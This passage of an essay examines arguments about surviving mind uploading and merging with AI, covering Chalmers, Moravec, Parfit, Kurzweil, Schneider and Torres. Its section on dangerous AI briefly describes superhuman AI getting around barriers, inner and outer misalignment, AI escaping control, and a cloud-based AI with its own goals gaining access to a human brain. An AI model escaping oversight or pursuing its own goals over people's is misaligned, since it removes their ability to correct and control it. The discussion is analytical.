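The case of Joe is less convincing to someone who already doubts that silicon can be conscious. A person who does not trust the finished robot when it says it is conscious has little reason to trust Joe's opinion of his own experience. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports a related complaint from the philosopher Ned Block that it is odd to call Joe healthy when his introspection is misfiring completely. Chalmers calls him healthy because he functions normally, but whether normal function is enough is in dispute.

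In Mogensen's own answer, Joe's experience never dims. The answer assumes that an experience is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that it has to be *brain* activity, much as water has to be H₂O. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, so the colours never fade to pink. But it becomes unclear whether the thing in Joe's skull still counts as a brain, so for a while there is no fact about whether he has the full, vivid experience or none at all. By the end he definitely has none. Joe therefore never has a dim experience to be mistaken about, and there is no particular neuron whose replacement ends his experience.

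Mogensen shows that someone who thinks consciousness needs a biological brain can accept everything in Chalmers's story except the conclusion, though he does not show that consciousness needs one. If that view is right, Moravec's patient would keep pressing the button and approving the next layer, and would end up as a machine that experiences nothing.

### McGinn, Moravec and the rock

The philosopher Colin McGinn raised a broader doubt in the New York Times in January 1999, when he reviewed *Robot* along with books by Kurzweil and Neil Gershenfeld. According to Tech Monitor, he thought all three relied too heavily on the Turing test. He also criticized them for assuming that people could build a conscious machine while knowing so little about how the brain produces consciousness.

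Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. "Hello, HAL", NYT Book Review, 3 Jan 1999*, replied mainly to McGinn's praise, in the review, for Searle's "Chinese room". In that thought experiment, a person follows rules for manipulating symbols to hold an intelligent conversation without understanding a word of it. Moravec calculated that each second of conversation would take the person perhaps 50,000 years and billions of paper notes. He argued that the understanding is in the changing pattern of symbols on the paper, and that it does not matter that the person lacks it.

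Moravec (1999), in *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999*, goes further and argues that a system that can attribute beliefs and feelings to others, as people do, can also attribute them to itself, and that this gives it an inner life. But a patient who had lost all experience would still attribute experience to themselves, so Moravec is assuming what McGinn and Searle doubt. He also cites evidence that particular patterns of brain activity go with particular feelings, but that evidence comes from brains and would be the same if only brains could feel.

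Both letters take up an objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If a mind is whatever we find by interpreting a physical process in the right way, then the jostling particles of a rock also contain a mind under some very complicated interpretation. Putnam thought this absurd and gave up the view. Moravec accepted that a rock contains such minds, and added that we can't reach them because nobody could work out the interpretation.

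If any interpretation will do, the patient's pattern already exists in countless rocks and will still be there after the patient dies. This is awkward for an advocate of uploading, because the surgery would give the patient's friends someone to talk to but do nothing for the patient. To avoid this conclusion, Moravec needs a rule about which physical processes carry a pattern. Chalmers's rule is that the parts must affect one another in the same way as the parts of the original. A simulated brain could meet that condition, but the particles of a rock presumably do not.

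### From small steps to one big one

Even if consciousness survives each step, it does not follow that the *person* does. Chalmers imagines a twin identical to him down to the molecule. The twin functions as he does and has the same kind of experiences, but if somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. So the second premise needs more than preserved function. The best candidate is an unbroken stream of consciousness, which is why it helps that Moravec's patient stays awake.

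To support the third premise, Chalmers imagines that surgeons replace one per cent of a man's brain each month. If the man, Dave, is the same person after each month as before it, he is the same person after a hundred months. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that replacing a particular one per cent killed him or that survival comes in degrees and he dies gradually. If the surgeons work in smaller pieces, the first option implies that replacing a single neuron killed him. Chalmers answers the second by saying that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. This works against someone who thinks survival depends on keeping the same matter, but less well against someone who thinks a living brain must continue, since Dave's brain stays alive through ordinary turnover but not through the surgery.

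Moravec also counts the instant scan as survival, and calls the contrary view "an understandable misconception". Chalmers shows how one might argue for this. If Dave survives having his brain replaced over years, it is hard to see why he wouldn't survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and at the limit the surgeons replace everything at once. One can resist the last step by saying that the person survives only because there are half-replaced brains in between. A ship whose planks are all replaced over the years is still the same ship, but a replica built from scratch is arguably a new one.

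Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would survive instant uploading too, but he would hesitate before trying it. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation into new matter, and 31 per cent said the person dies.

### One traveller, two receivers

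Moravec defends the instant scan using the matter transmitter from science fiction. It scans a traveller, takes the body apart atom by atom, and sends the description to a receiver, which builds an identical body from local atoms. The traveller is killed if body identity is correct, but survives the trip if pattern identity is correct. However, if two receivers pick up the same transmission, they produce two people who both remember stepping into the transmitter.

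Moravec says the original and the copy are both you. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which is still one message however many books print it. In his view, the two bodies hold one person for a moment, and if somebody destroys either of them instantly, nobody has died. Their experiences then diverge, and after a year they are two people, so killing one is murder. In between, the loss from destroying one grows with time, so a recent backup should comfort someone in danger. He dismisses any remaining fear of death as "an evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past."

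One person cannot be the same person as two different people. If the traveller is the same person as both the one on the left and the one on the right, then those two must be the same person as each other, and after a year they plainly aren't.

Moravec can say that by then each has become someone new, since he holds that a person who "evolves for a while" becomes a different person. But someone who is never transmitted also changes in a year, so by that rule nobody survives for long, copied or not. The comparison with a message doesn't explain how a person can stay the same while constantly changing, because a message stays the same by not changing.

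The philosopher Derek Parfit recalls in *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* that split-brain cases, the same ones behind Moravec's plan for the corpus callosum, drew him into philosophy. If surgeons put each half of someone's brain in a different body, does that person survive as both? Parfit considers the objection that if "survive" implies identity, surviving as both makes no sense, because you cannot be two people. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), his favourite answer is that the question has no answer, and that this doesn't matter because identity is not what we should care about in survival.

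What we should care about, he argues, is psychological continuity, the way that memories, intentions and character carry forward. He calls this relation R. The lecture notes *What Matters in Survival* put the point as a sum:

personal identity = relation R + uniqueness

With one receiver, only one person steps out. A second receiver takes away that uniqueness, but the traveller's relation to each person who steps out is exactly what it would have been if the other receiver had been switched off. Losing uniqueness can hardly be as bad as dying, so the traveller has no reason to sabotage the second machine.

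This gives Moravec most of what he wanted, though he can no longer say that he is preserved, only that what matters about him is. Chalmers suspects that more is lost. He thinks we care about our future selves because we assume that they really are us, in some deep sense. Without that assumption, it is unclear why continuity of memory should give anyone a reason for special concern about an upload, or about the person who wakes up in their own bed tomorrow. He admits that he could not stop caring anyway.

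### Kurzweil's copy

Kurzweil starts from the same idea as Moravec and finds it much less comforting. In Kurzweil (2002), in *Who am I?*, somebody scans and copies him while he sleeps. In the morning they announce the good news that he now exists in a more durable form, so they won't be needing his old body and brain. "I may beg to differ," he writes. His reasoning goes:

1. A perfect copy of me is not me, because I could still be here and might not even know about it.
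2. So if someone copies me and then destroys me, that is the end of me, even if nobody else can tell.
3. Gradual replacement ends in the same state, with the new version present and the old one gone. So it is the end of me too.
4. But my body already replaces its matter within weeks, and only my pattern persists. So either I am constantly ending, or one of these steps is wrong.

Kurzweil took the argument no further in 2002. Chalmers examines the move from the first step to the second and finds a possible way to block it: a person may survive as whichever later being is their closest continuation. The copy would then be Kurzweil if the original were gone, but not if the original were still asleep in the next room. The drawback is that a person's survival would depend on what happens to somebody else.

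The third step is weaker because two processes can end in the same state and still differ in what they preserve, as with the repaired ship and the replica. Copying makes a second brain while the first still exists, whereas gradual replacement changes a single brain in stages, each growing out of the one before. Kurzweil calls the two cases "entirely equivalent" without considering whether this difference in history matters.

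The fourth step overstates the biology, because most neurons in the cortex are as old as the person, and so is much of their DNA. But the body does eventually replace most of its matter, which is enough for his argument.

*The Singularity Is Near* discusses the same dilemma, and *Who am I + What am I* (Kurzweil, 2023) is a lightly edited version of the old essay, still without an answer. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil calls the copy "You 2" and leans towards counting gradual replacement as survival, since our bodies already renew themselves that way. This fits the future he recommends for himself, in which artificial parts join his living brain over many years and no copy takes his place.

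## Kurzweil's case for surviving by merging with AI

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that scanning and uploading a brain would become feasible around the late 2030s. But he expected most people to leave biology more slowly, by adding artificial parts to their living brains until those parts did most of the thinking.

### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil pictured these parts as nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. Billions of them would travel through the bloodstream into the brain's capillaries, its finest blood vessels, and settle beside the neurons. They would detect when a neuron fires, and could make it fire or keep it from firing. Kurzweil pointed out that researchers at the Max Planck Institute had already built transistors that could do this without touching the neuron. A surgeon can put an implant in only a few places, whereas nanobots could work all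 over the brain and leave on command.

The nanobots would create virtual reality by blocking the signals from the senses and substituting others. They would expand the mind by adding fast artificial connections to the brain's hundred trillion slow ones and by linking the brain to AI. Kurzweil expected biological intelligence to stay roughly the same size while the machine part at least doubled in power every year. The machine part would start to dominate a person's thinking by the end of the 2030s, and in the 2040s it would be billions of times more capable than the biological part.

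*The Singularity Is Nearer* still includes the robots but focuses on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. According to a Cato Institute review, Kurzweil describes the neocortex as a simple module of about 100 neurons, repeated many times. Modules learn patterns and form hierarchies in which each level handles more abstract ideas than the one below. The skull limits how much neocortex a person can have, so Kurzweil would connect its upper levels wirelessly to more layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he says that this will feel like ordinary thinking, except that ideas will appear without our typing anything into a phone.

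Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted that merging with AI would expand human intelligence billions of times, but his 2024 book predicts millions of times by 2045. In 2005 he expected virtual reality for all the senses in the 2020s and mind-expanding nanobots around 2030. *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, his summary of the 2024 book, puts the nanobots in the late 2030s. His date for human-level AI is still 2029.

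### The argument

Kurzweil's case for merger runs:

1. AI will soon far exceed unaided people.
2. People can join their brains to it in time to share in its growth.
3. Someone who does this is still the same person, and still human.
4. So AI extends humanity instead of replacing it.

The third premise depends partly on what "human" means. In 2005 Kurzweil defined humanity as "the species that inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach". He still holds this view in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), where he says that people have already put language and purpose into a machine, and that it "did not come from Mars." He says, "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans." Kurzweil places AI in a line of tools going back to the first hominid who picked up a stick to reach a higher branch.

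If AI counts as human because people made it to extend themselves, as Kurzweil's definition implies, it is human whether or not anyone connects a brain to it. Kurzweil accepts this, writing that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". But then humanity would continue even if everyone now alive died without merging, and the argument becomes a version of Moravec's argument about descendants. Merging is supposed to let people now alive survive too, which requires that the technology to connect brains to AI arrive in time and that the person survive the merger.

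### Will the link arrive in time?

Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and "immediately soar past" it. If the nanobots that let people merge with AI come in the late 2030s, AI will be far ahead of people for most of a decade before anyone merges with it. Even if the first links come early in the 2030s, people will have to survive for a year or more without merging.

In 2005 Kurzweil had reason to expect AI and the technology for linking it to the brain to advance together, because he thought brain scanning would contribute to both. It would supply AI's software and show engineers how the brain encodes sensations and thoughts, which they need to know to build the link. Developers instead trained AI on human writing, without waiting for anyone to decode the brain. The success of language models therefore supports his forecast for AI but weakens his reason for thinking that people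 can keep up with it.

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it, were at a much earlier stage. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that Elon Musk's company Neuralink has implanted wireless chips in roughly a dozen people. Placing the electrodes requires drilling through the skull. The implants have let patients paralysed by spinal cord injuries control computers with their thoughts.

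Even with several times as many patients, these implants would still only get a person's intentions out of the brain. Kurzweil's link would also have to send ideas into the brain in a form the neocortex could use as its own.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company whose plans are closer to his. The user would inhale charged nanoparticles, like an allergy spray, and wear a cap containing magnetic coils. The cap would use the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. Like Kurzweil's nanobots, the particles would not require surgery, but they would need the cap to control them. Subsense has raised $27 million and is still doing preclinical work, including some experiments on mice. At the event announcing Kurzweil's role, it showed a nonfunctional mock-up of the cap. Oreskovic thinks the technology is years from use, if it ever leaves the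 laboratory.

Kurzweil's best reply is that AI will speed up the work. He expects self-improving AI and nanotechnology to mature together in the 2030s, and he could be right that superhuman researchers would solve problems that have held up human researchers. But they would still need to test devices in living brains, which takes time however clever the designer is. And if superhuman AI designs the link, people will have to trust that AI before they merge with it.

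### Dangerous AI

In 2005 Kurzweil proposed technical safeguards for nanobots, such as making them fetch a new code each time they copy themselves. He thought nothing similar would restrain a superhuman AI, because a greater intelligence would always find a way around barriers built by a lesser one. He recommended developing AI openly, in small steps that each have to succeed in the market, while encouraging liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in the society that produces it. He admitted that this was vague and might fail.

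Kurzweil's main hope for surviving AI was to merge with it. AI would be embedded in our bodies and brains, so "it will reflect our values because it will be us." *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes this line and objects, "But which of us?" The reviewer expects the answer to be the wealthy and powerful, at least at first. Even if everyone merged at once, the AI would reflect bad human values as well as good ones. Kurzweil himself says that the Singularity will amplify our ability to act on our destructive inclinations.

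By 2024 he was more specific. The Cato Institute review lists the three dangers he describes:

- In misuse, the AI does what its operators intend, but they intend harm.
- In outer misalignment, the programmers mean well but give the AI instructions that do not match their goals.
- In inner misalignment, the methods the AI learns for reaching its goal lead to behaviour nobody wanted.

Kurzweil recommends the Asilomar AI Principles, the Future of Life Institute's guidelines for responsible development. He told Science Friday that companies also have a strong motive to avoid harm because they would be liable for it. Guidelines and liability make sense while companies control their AI, but they offer little protection against an AI that has escaped control. Kurzweil does not treat success as guaranteed, and he writes that if people fail to meet the challenges of the 2030s, "our very survival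 is in question."

Merging with AI does not solve misalignment, because the part of the mind in the cloud would be an AI. Connecting a brain to it would give an AI that might have its own goals access to that brain. Kurzweil's nanobots could replace everything a person sees and stop their limbs from moving. In 2005 he expected that governments would occasionally have a legitimate need to monitor the software running in people's brains, though he saw the potential for abuse. So people could safely connect only after someone had worked out how to make AI reliably do what they want, and by then they would have much less need to merge with it for protection.

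### One part in a million

Even if the link arrives in time and the AI works as intended, a person who agrees to a millionfold expansion of their mind may not survive it, because the original brain would supply only about 0.0001 per cent of the expanded mind's capacity.

In a passage Fortune quotes, the philosopher Susan Schneider argues that even if chips could take over the brain's role in consciousness without ending it, "radical enhancement is still a major risk." Someone who changes too much may become a different person, so people who enhance themselves might end their own lives without knowing it.

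Her objection applies even to someone who accepts the gradual argument for uploading. That argument depends on each new part in Moravec's operation doing the same job as the tissue it replaces. Enhancement is meant to change how the person thinks, so a step that preserved everything would have failed. Pattern identity does not settle whether the person survives, because on that view a person lasts as long as the pattern does, and enhancement changes the pattern.

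Kurzweil answers that a living person's pattern changes too. He compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks, which persists although the water is always new. He also challenges his critics to say at what point an enhanced person would stop being human. He argues that someone with an artificial heart or a neural implant is still human, and that it would be silly to say a person with 500 million nanobots is human but one with more than 650 million is not.

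He is right that any such boundary would be arbitrary. But a series of small changes can end somewhere very different from where it began, as when a child becomes an adult. That example helps Kurzweil, though, because we think the child and the adult are the same person. The adult's abilities are far greater, but they developed from the child's, and some memories and character traits lasted throughout. In her short statement, Schneider does not say how much change is too much, or why such growth should be fatal.

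Kurzweil's merger may be much more abrupt, however. He says that by the time the link is available, the nonbiological part will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. A person who used all of it at once would go from a wholly biological mind to one less than 0.1 per cent biological. They could instead increase their use of it gradually, and would have good reason to on Kurzweil's own view of identity, but they would fall behind anyone less careful.

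The 2045 date leaves little time for caution. Going from a thousandfold to a millionfold expansion takes about ten doublings, or thirteen years at the current rate of one every sixteen months. If the nanobots arrive in 2038, there is time for only about five doublings by 2045. People could make up the difference by spending more on computing, but that would make the change even faster.

The brain might also be the most important part of the merged mind even if it does only a millionth of the computing. Like the simple goal-setting part of a robot company's software in Moravec's account, it could decide what the merged mind wants while the cloud works out how to get it.

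The brain's slowness makes this arrangement difficult. Kurzweil notes that neurons work at several hundred cycles per second and computers at several billion. In the roughly 150 milliseconds the brain takes to recognize an object, a computer goes through hundreds of millions of cycles. If the artificial part waits for the brain's approval, the merged person will be much slower than an AI without a brain. If it doesn't wait, it will make most of the decisions alone.

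Chalmers concludes that if we want to keep pace with machines, we will probably have to give up "our biological core entirely." Merger would then be a slow route to uploading and raise the same doubts about consciousness and identity. Kurzweil more or less agrees. In 2005 he expected the period of combined intelligence to give way eventually to a postbiological one, in which he hoped our values would still have influence. He is less worried than Chalmers because he already thinks of himself as a pattern that can outlast its material.

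### Who would count as humanity?

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) argues that even a successful merger would not preserve our species. Uploaded minds would have no bodies and would never age. They could share memories and personality traits so easily that the boundaries between individuals would break down, leaving a "giant amorphous digital hive mind." Torres thinks such beings would be a new species, "digital posthumans."

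This argument is about uploads, so it does not apply to someone who merely adds a link to a working brain. It does apply to the later stages of Kurzweil's plan, when little or nothing biological is left. In 2005 he replied to the general point by saying that "species" is a biological concept and that we are going beyond biology. That is a fair reason not to call the merged beings a new species, but also not to call them members of the old one. His answer on the hive mind is better. He says that machines will be able to join together and remain separate at the same time, so merged people would not have to give up being individuals. But Moravec's claim that all paths converge suggests that they might not remain individuals under pressure to compete.

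Torres also expects that very few people would get to merge, because the "tech oligarchs" would never let the masses join them. As evidence, Torres cites the gated communities and private bunkers of the very rich today. That is weak evidence about who would get a product that companies would presumably want to sell. Kurzweil told Science Friday that few people had phones in 2005 and that those phones did very little, but that now nobody goes out without one. Brain links might spread the same way.

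Cheap links would not make people equal, though. Someone who can spend a thousand times as much on computing as you can is ten doublings ahead. At sixteen months per doubling, you will always be about thirteen years behind, however cheap computing gets. That gap matters much more when the computing is part of a person's mind than when it is in a phone. According to *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil's book quotes Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, as warning that most Americans would not sit still while an elite uploaded itself.

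Some people would not want to merge. Kurzweil says that to them the superhuman intelligences will appear to be "our devoted servants", though looking after them will take only a trivial part of those intelligences' power. He discusses this in an imaginary conversation with a woman called Molly, who does not want to end up as a "revered pet". He tells her that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so keeping it will take very few resources, and compares this to our efforts to preserve the rain forest. Molly replies that we are "doing such a wonderful job with the rain forest." Her sarcasm is justified, because the intelligences might not choose to keep people alive even if doing so takes few resources.

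Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a similar case for merging in a 2017 essay. Torres quotes his view that we will be the first species to design our own descendants. In Altman's view, humans could either be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence", the small program that starts a larger one, and then fade away, or work out how to merge successfully. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wants to build "tools to augment and elevate people", "not entities to replace them."

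Torres treats the newer statement as an attempt to calm people worried about losing their jobs, and doubts it because of what Altman said before. The two statements can be read as compatible, since Altman proposed merging as a way to avoid being replaced. But they describe AI very differently. People have a reason to merge with a descendant that may outlive and replace them, but merging is an optional improvement if AI remains a tool they can use without becoming part of it. Kurzweil argues that people will need to merge with AI because it will exceed them, which assumes that they cannot keep it as a tool.
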